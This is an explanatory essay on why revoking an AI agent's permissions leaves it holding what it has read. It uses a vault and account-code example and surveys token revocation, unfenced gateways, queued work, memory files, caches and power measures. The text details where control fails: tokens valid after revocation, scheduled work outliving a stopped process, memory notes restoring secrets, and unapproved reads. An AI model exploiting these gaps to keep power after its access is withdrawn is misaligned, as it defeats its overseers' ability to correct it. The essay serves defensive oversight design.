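# Why taking away an AI agent's access does not take away what it has learned

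## Information, access and the parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that acts through software tools. It searches files, runs programs, sends messages and places orders, often for hours with nobody watching each step. The people who run an agent decide which tools it may use and which records it may read. They can later revoke a permission, so that the system refuses any further use of it. Revocation works well for tools but is much less effective for information the agent has already read.

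Suppose a company keeps its passwords, contracts and bank details in a digital vault, a server that answers read requests from approved users. The company lets an agent read the vault so that it can pay a supplier. The agent opens one record, finds a twelve-digit account code that the company's payment service accepts as proof that an order comes from the company, and pays the supplier. That evening, an administrator removes the agent from the list of approved users. The vault then refuses all the agent's requests, but the agent still has the code.

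The administrator took back a tool that needs somebody else's machine to do its part at every use. When the agent tries to use it, the server checks its list, finds no entry and returns an error. Some systems also remove the tool from the agent's view. In *RAMPART* (2026), a design for managing what a model sees, a coordinating program deletes the tool's description from the text that a subordinate agent receives. From the next call on, the subordinate cannot form a request for that tool, so the restriction does not depend on the subordinate obeying an instruction.

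Permissions can also depend on one another, and software can trace those dependencies. *ResidualAuth* (2026), a study of how language agents keep track of permissions, works through a case with several grants, one of which depends on another. Revoking the parent grant also disables its child, but the agent remains authorized because two unrelated grants still stand. It loses the right to edit a document only when a later event revokes one of those two. An administrator who wants to remove an agent's access to the vault may therefore have to find every grant that provides it, which can be tedious, but the company has all the records it needs. Knowledge of the account code does not depend on grants in this way. Revocation can reach a helper that borrowed the agent's vault permission, but not one that the agent told the digits, because the helper can use them without consulting the vault.

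### Why a fact does not come back

The difference comes from what economists call rivalry. In *Endogenous Technological Change*, Romer (1989) called a good purely rival if one person's use of it precludes another's, and purely non-rival if one person's use takes nothing away from anybody else's. A metal key to a strongroom is rival, so a company that has the key back knows that the last holder no longer has it. Romer contrasted a design for a new product with the ability to add. The ability to add is tied to a human body, which cannot be in two places at once, and teaching a second person costs as much as teaching the first. But any number of factories can work from the same design at the same time.

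Romer thought it mattered little that a design is always stored on some paper or disk that its owner could recover, because copying a design costs next to nothing compared with creating it. For twelve digits, the cost of a copy is too small to measure. When an agent reads a record, it is already making a copy. The vault sent the agent a duplicate of the record and kept the original, so there was nothing to return.

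Romer (1990), in *Are Nonconvexities Important for Understanding Growth?*, discussed some cases from newspapers of the time. Two former Du Pont employees had threatened to reveal how the company made Lycra, and had asked for $10 million. Another firm had used illicitly acquired drawings and metallurgical formulas to make replacement blades for General Electric's turbines, on whose design General Electric claimed to have spent more than $200 million. Romer found these thefts odd because the victims could go on using everything the thieves took. He used the cases in an argument about economic growth, but they also bear on recovery. If the police had returned every drawing to General Electric, the other firm could have kept making the blades from photocopies.

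Information can still be controlled. Romer distinguished rivalry from excludability, the owner's ability to prevent others from using a good, which depends on law and technology. Possessing a rival good is mostly enough to exclude others from it, but the owner of a non-rival good needs other means, such as encryption, copyright or an access list. The vault's access list excluded the agent until it read the record. After that, any exclusion has to happen elsewhere, for instance at the payment service. The company has reason to care who knows the code because the money in the account, unlike the code, is perfectly rival.

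Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, had earlier described the same problem from the seller's side. Any buyer of a piece of information can reproduce it at little or no cost and so destroy the seller's monopoly. Legal protection helps only in part, because productive use of the information tends to reveal it and because employees take it with them when they change firms. Arrow also described a paradox in which a buyer cannot tell what the information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for nothing. The paradox applies fairly directly to agents, because a company that wants an agent to judge whether a confidential file is relevant to its task must let the agent read the file. If the file turns out to be irrelevant, the agent has still read it.

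### What power means, and why people want to be able to withdraw it

An agent's power is the range of outcomes it can reliably bring about, which can also be measured formally. The outcomes must be reliable because anyone can type twelve random digits into the payment service and have one chance in a trillion of hitting the code, and we would not say that this gives everyone power over the account. An agent that knows the code but has no connection to the payment service, and nobody to pass the code to, cannot move any money either. Power comes from knowledge together with channels for using it, and revocation acts on the channels.

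An agent's remaining power is what it can still reliably bring about after its access is revoked. In the vault case, the agent can no longer look up other records or see changes the company has made since. If it can still reach the payment service, it can order payments from one account for as long as that service honours the code. Depending on the account, this may be a small remainder or nearly all the power that mattered, and the company cannot tell which from the vault's access list.

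Plans for using agents safely rely on being able to withdraw access, because nobody can test an agent completely before giving it real access. A company grants access on the understanding that an administrator can undo the decision if the agent misbehaves or an outsider hijacks it with planted instructions. If so, the damage from misjudging the agent is limited to what it does before somebody notices. If the decision can't be undone, the damage can continue, and the company ought to have demanded far stronger assurance before granting access. An administrator who believes that revoking access has undone the decision, when it has only closed one channel, is accepting more risk than they realise.

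*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, traces this mistake to an older way of building agents. An agent used to receive a task, finish it and reset, so designers could consider each task separately. If the prompt was clean and the tool calls were authorized, the agent was behaving well. But when an agent retains information, something it stored in March can influence or even authorize an action in June. One example in the survey is a stored credential that keeps granting access long after the user meant it to expire. The survey proposes that a stored record should influence an action only while a current, unrevoked permission covers it. That seems like the right aim, but it requires software that can identify which records came from the vault. Researchers have also worked more on retrieving stored information than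 on forgetting it or undoing its effects. Of the 435 works in the survey's collection, which is not exhaustive, 269 deal with retrieval, 66 deal with forgetting, and 27 offer any way to roll back the effects of stored information.

### Where an agent holds what it has read

The twelve digits can be in the agent's context, its long-term memory, the model's weights, or files and messages the agent has left elsewhere. Different people control these places, and the digits last for very different lengths of time in each.

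The **context** is the text that a language model receives while it works, including instructions, messages and the results of tool calls. The vault's reply went into the context first. The model itself carries nothing over from one call to the next. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) explains that a conversation does not alter the model's parameters; the surrounding software stores the messages separately and supplies them again as context. Whoever runs that software can therefore decide what the model sees next.

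An agent's context normally ends with the session. Anthropic's *Using agent memory*, part of the documentation for the company's Claude models, describes a hosted service in which each session starts with a fresh context, and any state the agent built up is lost when the session ends. Anthropic keeps the session's transcript, however, until the customer deletes it. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, likewise keeps the stored state of its agent service until it is deleted, and by default holds logs for detecting abuse for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires. Customers can apply to have OpenAI retain no content, but the agent service is not eligible. A code can therefore be gone from the agent's context while the provider still stores it.

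Providers also cache some of the model's computation. When a model reads a text, it calculates intermediate results for each fragment, called key-value tensors, and providers save these to avoid repeating the work when a later request starts the same way. According to OpenAI's guide to prompt caching, the cache holds the tensors and not the text, and a later request can reuse them only if its opening matches exactly. So if the developer removes the code from the context, the tensors computed from it do not bring it back. The guide also describes how someone who submits guesses and watches for cache hits could learn whether matching text had been processed before. Giving each customer a separate cache key helps prevent this.

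Caches are short-lived. For its newer models, OpenAI keeps entries for at least 30 minutes, or at least 12 hours at a higher price. It may keep them longer, but it stores the tensors for at most 24 hours. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* gives a default lifetime of five minutes, with one hour as an option, and entries are deleted promptly after they expire. Each use renews the period, so an agent that works without long pauses can keep an entry cached well beyond five minutes.

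**Long-term memory** is storage outside the model from which an agent retrieves information in later sessions. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes an arrangement in which the files are kept on the developer's own storage. Claude requests an operation, such as creating a file, and the developer's program carries it out. Nothing expires unless the developer makes it expire. The service also adds a standing instruction to the context, which tells Claude to check the memory directory before doing anything else, record progress as it works, and assume that the context might disappear at any moment. This is sensible advice for long tasks, but it also encourages the agent to move information from the temporary context into lasting files. Anthropic notes that Claude usually refuses to write sensitive information into these files, and advises developers who want a stronger guarantee to filter the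 contents themselves.

Anthropic also hosts memory for its customers, in collections of text documents called memory stores. Several sessions can share a store, so one agent may read what another writes. A customer attaches a store when a session begins and cannot detach it while the session runs, but can still edit or delete individual memories. The service saves a version of a memory in the store's history each time the memory changes. If the company deletes the note that contains the account code, each old version of that note normally survives for 30 days after it was written, unless someone scrubs it with a separate command. Few operators would simply switch memory off, because there are good commercial reasons to keep it. In Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, one customer credits memory with 97 percent fewer first-pass errors at 27 percent lower cost, though this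 is a testimonial and not a controlled trial.

**Weights.** A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that hold what it learned. The account code does not ordinarily end up in the weights. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data that customers send through its programming interface unless they opt in. The code is more likely to enter a model's weights if the company itself later trains a model on transcripts of its agents' work. Ding and colleagues also describe experimental agents that write lessons into small sets of additional weights as they work.

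Information in a model's weights lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model, and whoever has the file controls that information. If the model's maker has published it for download, that may be thousands of people. Romer's example of a rival good was the ability to add, but in a model that ability is part of a file and can be copied as easily as a design. Engineers also can't delete a fact from the weights the way they would delete a row from a table. Removing it takes special unlearning methods, and their results are uncertain.

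**Files and messages elsewhere.** To pay the supplier, the agent had to send the code to the payment service, which may have logged it. The agent may also have put the code in a spreadsheet, an email to the accounts department or a request to another agent. OpenAI tells its customers that data an agent sends to outside tool servers falls under the retention policies of the firms that run them. OpenAI's agents run programs in temporary workspaces, whose contents are deleted when the workspace expires. The other copies have no normal lifespan, and the company may not know whom to ask about them.

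Information can also spread without being copied in a recognizable form. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents*, give the example of a scheduling assistant that remembers a user's medical restriction and proposes an appointment to suit it. The booking service receives only the chosen time, which already reflects the restriction, and a later session can recover the restriction itself from a summary. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), another survey, concludes that whoever removes an original has to check copies, summaries and derived rules separately, and deletion often fails at that step.

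Information cleared from one of these places can also return from another. Suppose the administrator closes the vault and also ends the agent's session, which empties its context. When a new session starts the next morning, the agent follows its standing instruction to open its memory directory first. It finds yesterday's progress notes, which contain the twelve digits, so the digits are back in its context before it does any work and without any request to the vault.

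## What withdrawing permission stops and what it leaves

When the administrator removed the agent from the vault's list of approved users, the change took effect at the next request because a single server checked a single list. Few companies have a setup this simple. An agent that works with a document store, a calendar and a payment service usually carries tokens, which are strings of characters that a service accepts as proof that someone authorized a request. A token can keep working after the person who authorized it changes their mind, and work the agent has delegated can continue after its tokens stop working. So even apart from what the agent remembers, revoking access may not stop everything it was meant to stop.

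### From a grant to a refused request

In OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for tokens, the person who controls a resource grants a program permission to use it. An authorization server then issues an access token, which the program presents to the service that holds the resource. Often the server also issues a refresh token, which the program exchanges for new access tokens as the old ones expire. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how to revoke these tokens. The program sends the token, along with its own credentials, to a dedicated address on the authorization server. The server checks the credentials, confirms that it issued the token to that program, and invalidates it. If the token was a refresh token, a server that can revoke access tokens should also invalidate those based on the same grant. The service then refuses any invalidated access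 token the program presents.

A success code from the server does not prove that a token has been revoked. The server sends the same code for a token it has just invalidated and for a string that was never a valid token, because neither will work afterward. A script that submits the wrong string can therefore report success while the real token stays valid. The standard also requires the program itself to request revocation, which suits a user logging out of a website but is poorly suited to an agent that has misbehaved. Owners can withdraw a grant in other ways. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposed one for emergencies, in which a security tool asks the authorization server to revoke all of a user's tokens with a single request. The draft expired in August 2026 without becoming a standard.

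How soon the service refuses the agent depends on how it checks tokens. Some tokens are only references that the service must check with the authorization server at every use, so a revocation takes effect at once. Others are self-contained, so the service can verify them alone and will accept them until they expire, unless it has a separate way to receive revocation notices. As Lodderstedt and colleagues note, designers often settle for short-lived access tokens. The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. If an access token lasts an hour and the administrator revokes the refresh token ten minutes in, the agent may still have access for another fifty minutes.

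In larger systems, a revocation can get stuck in more places. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies agents whose tool calls pass through gateways, each of which keeps its own copy of the permissions. It divides a revocation into six stages: the issuer records it, queues a message and gets an acknowledgement; the receiver stores the message; every gateway installs the refusal; and no forbidden effect occurs during a set observation period. In the main experiment, two receivers each served four gateways, and the researchers cut only the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the revocation. Of the 225 test calls, 112 went to its four gateways, which let them all through, and each call wrote a file or a database row. The same thing happened in all thirty repetitions, and again on a second set of machines.

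The share of calls that got through follows from the layout, so it does not measure how often such faults occur. But it shows that a revocation can be "delivered and stored" while part of the system does not enforce it at all. Liu and colleagues also let a live agent work through ten tasks and revoked its authority after its first tool call. When the gateways had installed the refusal, the agent made 31 further calls across the runs, none of which succeeded. When they had not, it made 344 further calls, which changed files or database records 145 times.

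### Work that outlives the process

An administrator may try to cut off an agent by stopping it, but work the agent has already handed off can continue. Suppose the agent has queued a payment for Friday and asked a second agent to reconcile the invoices. The administrator then cancels the task, gets a successful reply, revokes the token that started the work, and watches the process exit. A remote worker can still make the payment on Friday because the queue had already accepted the message. Zhu and Wang (2026) built their analysis on a case of this kind in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*.

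All three observations were true, but none of them showed the state of the queue. A cancellation reply means that a service accepted the request or tried to act on it. The main protocols that connect agents to tools and to one another treat cancellation as cooperative, which is reasonable because a remote service may already have passed the point where it can stop. The exit of a process proves that the process has ended, but not that the work it handed to others has stopped. Revoking a token invalidates that token, but it may not affect a second token derived from it, or a job that a service checked only on submission.

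Handing work on in this way is ordinary for an agent. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference* for Claude Code, its coding agent, Claude can, without asking the user, start a sub-agent with its own context or schedule a prompt for later in the session. Scheduled prompts are tied to the session, but they come back if the user resumes it before they expire.

Some of this leftover work should continue. *ResidualAuth* describes an agent that schedules a data export before the organization revokes the permission it gave the agent's manager. The export should still run if the organization had also authorized the agent directly, but must not run if the agent's permission came only through the manager. Before the revocation, the current permissions are the same in both cases, so a system that stores only those permissions can't determine whether the export should run afterward.

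The company also cannot safely leave the decision to the agent. In one test, four open-weight language models read short extracts of the event history and judged sixteen pairs of such cases, with a pair counted only if the model got both halves right. Each model got at most two pairs right. When a trusted component also supplied the correct current decision, each got fifteen or sixteen.

### Cutting one delegation

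Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, worked out which agents should lose their authority when somebody withdraws a single delegation. They draw the agents as points and each delegation as an arrow from the agent that gives authority to the one that receives it. The arrows start from roots, the parties whose authority everyone accepts. An agent is authorized if at least one unbroken path of arrows leads to it from a root. If *G* is the whole graph and *e* the withdrawn arrow, the agents that should lose authority are

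*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*),

that is, those a path reached before the withdrawal and no path reaches after it.

A finance agent and a procurement agent have both delegated invoice checking to a shared agent, which has delegated part of the job to a specialist. If the company withdraws the finance agent's delegation, the formula identifies no agents to stop, because the shared agent still has its authority from procurement. A simpler system that cut off every agent downstream of finance would stop both the shared agent and the specialist, disrupting work that procurement was entitled to order. A system can also stop too few agents. If finance had been the only source of authority and the specialist ran at another firm, a system that tracked only its own firm's agents would stop the shared agent but miss the specialist.

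Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals on records from agent workflows they had built in LangGraph, a common framework. In 320 withdrawals, a shared agent had a second source of authority. Their method preserved that authority every time, while cutting off everything downstream never did. In 880 withdrawals, authority had to end at a different organization, and the single-organization method left some of that authority active every time.

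They also found that checking withdrawals one at a time can miss agents that should stop when several delegations are revoked at once. If finance and procurement both withdraw permission from an agent they share, it should stop. But a program that considers each withdrawal separately finds a path through the other department both times and leaves the agent running. Across nearly 40,000 sampled sets of withdrawals in random graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one agent about 21 percent of the time. Removing all the withdrawn delegations before looking for paths fixes this and takes a couple of milliseconds for 2,000 agents.

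VERA determines which agents should lose authority but relies on other software to deliver that decision, so the stuck gateways described earlier could still prevent it from taking effect. VERA also treats any one path as enough to give an agent authority, so a company that requires two managers to approve every payment would need a different formula. Its output is always a list of agents, which does not include actions they have already scheduled, such as a payment queued for Friday.

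### Proving that a withdrawn authority can do nothing more

Zhu and Wang address the queued payment. Their goal is root-scoped quiescence, a state in which a withdrawn authorization can cause no new effects anywhere in a declared set of services, even if the same agents are still working under other authorizations.

The protocol first records the authorization as retired in a permanent ledger, so that nobody can issue or extend authority under it. Work already under way could still continue, so each service that can produce an effect installs a fence, a rule at the point of final acceptance that refuses anything relying on the retired authorization. The service then reports what it accepted before the fence went up, what is still open, and which messages it exchanged with other services. A verifier matches each sent message with a record of its outcome, because two services can both correctly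 report empty queues while a message is travelling between them. Shared work may continue under an independent authorization, but the system must explicitly switch it over.

The verifier returns one of three verdicts:

- *Quiescent* means that every service has reported, every fence is up and every message is accounted for.
- *Not-Quiescent* means that the verifier has found something specific that is still live.
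- *Indeterminate* means that evidence is missing or contradictory.

A timeout never counts as success, so if the administrator has no way to query an outside service, fence it or see its work expire, the verdict stays Indeterminate however long they wait. That seems right, since a service with a payment pending may look the same from outside as one with nothing pending.

Zhu and Wang tested a working version on 17 scenarios, and all came out as they had specified in advance. Six ended Quiescent, three Not-Quiescent and two Indeterminate. In two others, cancellation alone failed, and the last four checked that the system correctly handled repeated or improper requests. The most informative runs compared three ways of stopping the same scheduled effect. With cancellation alone, the worker acknowledged the order to stop and then produced the effect anyway. Retiring the authorization without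 a fence gave the same result. With the fence in place, the service refused the effect, even after a restart. A separately written checker gave the same result for all 17 scenarios and rejected 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified.

These runs used a local test system with harmless stand-ins for real effects and no outside provider. They support the protocol's logic, but they don't show whether a bank or software vendor would supply the reports it needs. Until these providers do, an honest verifier will often have to answer Indeterminate.

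Even a Quiescent verdict is deliberately limited. Effects that a service accepted before it was fenced remain in force. The certificate records them, but reversing them is a separate job. The verdict does not guarantee that every process has stopped, that the task reached a sensible end, or that physical consequences have ceased. Zhu and Wang also explicitly say that it does not cover erasing information already observed.

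That last exclusion is a problem for the vault. An order to the payment service depends on the twelve-digit code, not on the withdrawn grant. Unless the payment service starts checking who is placing the order, the certificate does not cover it. The company could then hold a valid certificate for everything that is covered and still lose the money.

### How far the information has travelled

According to Zhou and Zhang's (2026) survey of recent research, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the effect of revoking access depends on how far the information has already spread. Withdrawing access to a source can block future reads. Information that the agent's software has already stored needs controls on its later use and release. No change to access rights can recall information that has reached a recipient.

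In the vault case, blocking future reads helps a lot, because the agent opened only one record and the vault may hold hundreds. A company that revokes access quickly can limit a leak to the few records the agent has already opened.

The stored information includes the digits in the agent's context, in its progress notes and in any spreadsheet it saved on the company's machines. Removing the agent from the vault's list deletes none of these copies. The company controls the machines, so it can delete the notes or use information-flow control, which tracks where data came from and restricts where it may go, but it first has to know that the notes exist. Zhou and Zhang mention cached results that remain after access to their source is lost, and a cache is easy to overlook because nobody decided to create it.

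Copies the agent has already sent are harder to remove. Say it sent the digits to a helper agent, to a colleague in the accounts department and to the supplier, who had asked for a payment reference. If the helper runs on the company's own platform, its copy is still stored information, and the company can end the helper's session and clear its memory. If another firm runs the helper, the company can ask that firm to do the same but will probably have to take its word for it. The colleague may delete the email but remember the number, or have it on a sticky note. The supplier's obligations depend on the contract. The copies all contain the same twelve digits but differ in who controls the place where each one is kept.

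Delegation graphs do not help to find everyone who has the payment code. When one agent delegates to another, the system can record a link that somebody may later cut, but an agent that includes the code in a message passes on the ability to pay without creating a link. The vault's log will show a single read, however many people and programs end up with the code. The company needed to act before the message was sent. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it. A company that had kept the two permissions separate could have let the agent use the code for one payment and stopped it from sending the code to anyone.

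Revoking an agent's authority leaves open whether a service completed the requests the agent had already submitted. Suppose the agent ordered a payment and the connection timed out. Revocation prevents it from trying again, but the first order may already have gone through. According to Zhou and Zhang, only the payment service can confirm whether it did, and until then the company should keep the order on its books as a payment that may have happened. If the payment went through, the bank may be able to return the money. Database engineers have long used compensating actions, such as refunding a charge, when they cannot simply cancel a step. The survey points out, however, that no compensating action undoes a disclosure to an outsider.

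### Why reading gets less scrutiny than writing

If the company cannot take a disclosure back, the read that makes it possible deserves some care. Claude Code's defaults mostly guard other actions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode for sensitive work, in which the user reviews actions one by one, but it lists "Reads only" as what runs without approval. The user must approve most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In Anthropic's table of approvals, permission to edit files lasts until the session ends and permission for a shell command can be permanent within a project, while file reads need no approval.

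In Manual mode, Claude's file tools need the user's approval to open anything outside the folders the user assigned to the session. An optional setting applies the same rule to shell commands that read files, even in the mode that otherwise skips all checks. On several of Anthropic's paid plans, sessions now start in an automatic mode, where a second model reviews actions instead of the user, so the user sees fewer permission prompts.

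There are strong reasons to let an agent read files without asking. A coding agent may open hundreds of files in an afternoon, and a user who had to approve each one would soon stop reading the requests. An agent also has to look around before anyone can tell which permissions its task needs. Zhou and Zhang accept this and suggest authorizing limited exploration first, then deciding on the remaining permissions.

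But the rule sorts actions by whether they change something the user can see, so the agent needs approval to edit a program but not to open a settings file that contains a database password. A developer who keeps earlier versions of the program can undo the edit in seconds. Opening the settings file changes nothing on the disk, but it lets the agent do something it could not do a minute earlier, and the user has no command that reverses this.

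Letting an agent read freely is fairly safe as long as approval checks hold, because a password does no harm until the agent uses it, and using it takes a shell command or a network connection that requires approval. But an approval applies regardless of what the agent knows when it runs the command. If a user permanently allows an upload script on Monday, the agent can run it on Thursday without asking again, even if it has read the password in between. Rules against particular commands can also fail. Anthropic warns that a rule blocking a program by name can miss the same program when Claude invokes it in another form. Where the restriction has to hold, it recommends a sandbox, which limits what any process can reach.

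Users can also block Claude from reading a file. The rule covers Claude's own file tools and common shell commands for displaying files, but not a search of the whole folder that never names the file, or a script that opens the file itself. Anthropic recommends the sandbox for these cases too. A new rule takes effect from Claude's next tool call, even mid-task. If Claude opened a password file one call earlier, the rule will stop it from opening the file again, but the password will still be in its context.

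## How to measure the power that remains after access ends

When the administrator took the agent off the vault's list, the number of vault permissions it held fell from one to zero. That number is easy to audit, but it describes only the access list. A measure of remaining power has to describe what the agent can still bring about. It should fall when revocation removes an ability and otherwise stay the same.

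Researchers have two well-developed candidate measures of this power, empowerment and POWER. Both measure the options open to an agent, and neither requires knowing what the agent wants. But as researchers usually compute them, both give the same value whether or not the agent knows the account code.

### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, were looking for a measure of control that would apply equally to a bacterium, a chimpanzee and a robot. They treated an agent's actions as a message sent into the world, and its later sensor readings as the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the largest amount of information the actions could put into the later state:

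*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*)

Here *A* is a sequence of actions and *S* is the later state as the agent senses it. Their mutual information, *I*(*A*; *S*), is the average number of bits *S* provides about which actions the agent chose. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions, so empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it actually does.

If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) illustrates this with a maze of ten by ten cells and an agent that has five moves. The agent can reach 11 cells from the most cramped spot, which gives it 3.46 bits of empowerment, and 46 cells from the best spot, which gives it 5.52 bits. Chance lowers the figure, which fits the idea of power as something reliable, because you can infer little about what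 the agent was trying to do from a state it reached by luck.

Whoever measures this power also has to decide which features of the later state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) includes this choice in the formula as a sensor that picks out the features the agent is trying to control. The choice matters a good deal. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) constructed a case in which an assistant that maximises a person's empowerment chooses an interface with many switches irrelevant to the person's goals over one that would let the person achieve any of those goals. Similarly, an agent that can rename ten thousand files has a lot of empowerment but may be unable to move any money. For the vault, it makes sense to count only whether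 money has left each account.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, started from goals instead. They imagined many possible goals, asked how well an agent could do on each one from its present state, and took the average. A goal here is a reward function *R*, which assigns a number to every state of the world. For a state *s*,

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average over *R* of [best(*R*, *s*) − *R*(*s*)],

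where best(*R*, *s*) is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from *s*, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward the agent gets merely for being where it already is. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each final state has a random reward between 0 and 1. An agent that can reach only one final state can expect a reward of 1/2. If it can choose between two, it takes the better one and can expect 2/3. With *n* to choose from, it can expect *n*/(*n* + 1).

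### How knowledge drops out of the calculation

Turner and colleagues worked with fully observed worlds, in which a policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The correct account code is part of the state, so some policy submits the right code in every case, and the search for the largest total reward finds that policy. An agent that has never seen the vault therefore gets the same POWER as one that has memorised it. By this reasoning, anyone standing in front of a safe has the power to open it, because some sequence of turns would open it. Turner and colleagues noted that most real tasks are only partly observable, and left them to future work.

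Empowerment, as researchers usually calculate it, depends on what the agent can sense after it acts, but not on what it knows beforehand. *Empowerment – an Introduction* shows the effect of sensing with a grid containing a box that the agent can push. If the agent can't sense the box, the box makes no difference to its empowerment. If it can, its empowerment is higher near the box, although its actions lead to the same states of the world as before. What the agent knows beforehand has no effect because the calculation takes the true state of the world as given and maximises over actions separately for each state. If the correct code is 417093, the maximisation includes submitting 417093, and if it is 417094, the maximisation includes submitting that, whether or not the agent knows the code.

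The trouble comes from the order of two operations, averaging and maximising. Let *r* be the true state of the world, including the code, and let *k* be what the agent knows about it. Then there are three quantities to distinguish:

- *E*(state known) is the average over *r* of max *I*(*A*; *S* | *r*). The best actions may differ for every code.
- *E*(nothing known) is max *I*(*A*; *S*), after averaging the effects of each action over all the codes there might be. One way of choosing actions has to serve for every code.
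- *E*(knowledge) is the average over *k* of max *I*(*A*; *S* | *k*). The actions may differ only where the agent's knowledge differs.

They always stand in the order *E*(nothing known) ≤ *E*(knowledge) ≤ *E*(state known). For remaining power, the company needs *E*(knowledge).

Klyubin and colleagues had already remarked in 2005 that knowing the state of the channel could increase empowerment, but they set that case aside. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv returned to it in *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), where they distinguished "objective" empowerment, which uses the true state, from a "subjective" version that uses only what the agent has sensed. They pointed out that the agent's full history of actions and sensor readings is an upper limit on what it can know. They also showed that extra information never lowers empowerment, since the agent can ignore it. Yet *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence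 of Complex Behavior in Groups* still maximises from the true starting state, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that everyone involved can see the whole state.

POWER needs the same correction. The standard tool is a belief state, which assigns a probability to each possible state of the world based on everything the agent has observed. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) explains that the belief state contains everything in the history needed to choose well, so replacing states with beliefs turns a partly observed problem into a fully observed one. POWER is then well defined again, as long as the agent is required to act the same way in any two worlds it cannot tell apart. Exact solutions are extremely hard to compute for tasks of fixed length, and no general method can exist for tasks without a time limit.

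A kitchen simulation shows what can go wrong without the restriction. In *Epistemic Side Effects*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith (2023) had a robot cook a meal in a kitchen that a person would use next, and rewarded it for leaving the person well placed to do their own task. One version of the robot assumed that the person could see everything. It knocked over a wet-floor sign, which such a person would not need, and the real person slipped. Another version considered what the person could observe and walked around the sign. That version did the person no harm in any of five experiments, while the version that assumed full sight did harm in three. The same correction to the mathematics applies here, although the paper is concerned with people losing useful knowledge rather than a machine gaining it.

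### Why learning has no way back

Game theorists use information sets, which are groups of situations that a player cannot tell apart, to describe what the player knows. Before the agent reads a random 20-bit code, a single information set contains 1,048,576 situations, one for each possible code. After the agent reads it, each possible code has its own information set.

*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definition of perfect recall. For a situation *h*, let seq(*h*) be the list of information sets the agent has passed through and actions it has taken to reach *h*. An information set has perfect recall if seq(*h*) = seq(*h*′) for every two situations *h* and *h*′ in it. This means the agent can always reconstruct its own past from what it now knows.

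Suppose the agent has read a different code in each of two situations. Reading put it into a different information set in each, so the two lists differ. Later events, such as revocation, new instructions or a year of idleness, add entries to the lists but remove none. The lists can therefore never become equal, and no later information set can contain both situations. This means the agent will always be able to tell which code it read.

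An agent can remember an account's old code without knowing the current one. Klassen and colleagues count something as knowledge only if it is true, so an agent can lose knowledge while its beliefs stay the same. One of their examples is a changed password. If the company changes an account's code, an agent with perfect recall will remember the old one but may be unable to do anything with it, so it can lose power without forgetting anything.

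The calculation also assumes perfect recall, but real agents often forget, for instance when a session ends and they lose its context. Sometimes designers want them to forget. Tewolde and colleagues mention a medical system that screens blood donors and deletes what it learned about the unsuitable ones. But an administrator who cannot check that every copy is gone would be wise to assume perfect recall anyway, because a single surviving note restores the knowledge.

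### Eight accounts

Suppose the vault holds the codes for eight accounts. Each code is a random 20-bit number, about as hard to guess as a six-digit PIN, and the payment service allows one attempt per account. Each account ends up either emptied or untouched. The agent can reach the payment service throughout.

Without the codes, the agent can either submit a guess or leave the account alone. Each guess succeeds with probability *p* = 2⁻²⁰, slightly less than one in a million. If the agent guesses in a fraction *q* of cases, the mutual information is very nearly *p* × *q* × log₂(1/*q*). This is largest when *q* is 1/*e*, or about 37 percent, which gives a capacity of *p*/(*e* ln 2), or about half a millionth of a bit per account.

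If the agent knows the code for an account, it can choose which of the two states the account ends in, which is 1 bit. If it knows all eight codes, it can choose any of 256 combinations, which is 8 bits. Revoking its access to the vault doesn't change what it can do at the payment service, so the figure stays at 8. The figure falls to 3 if the company changes five of the codes, and returns to the starting value if every copy of the codes is erased.

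| | Vault permissions | Empowerment with the true state assumed known | Empowerment limited to what the agent knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 1 | 8 bits | 0.000004 bits |
| After reading all eight codes | 1 | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| After revocation | 0 | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| After five codes change | 0 | 8 bits | 3 bits |
| After erasure of every copy | 0 | 8 bits | 0.000004 bits |

The permission count changes only once, at revocation, even though the agent's power over the accounts does not change then. The usual version of empowerment never changes.

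The first row covers only payment orders. If the agent still has vault access and enough time to read before it pays, it can already bring about any of the 256 combinations, so its power is 8 bits before it has read anything. Most published calculations would leave this out because they are open-loop, meaning that the agent fixes all its actions in advance and so cannot use a code it reads on the way. In a closed-loop calculation, such as the one Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use, later actions may depend on earlier observations. By this measure, reading the codes adds nothing to what an agent with vault access can do, and only changes how much power the company can remove by revoking access. Revoking access before the first read cuts the agent's power from 8 bits to four millionths of a bit, but revoking it after the last read does not reduce that power at all.

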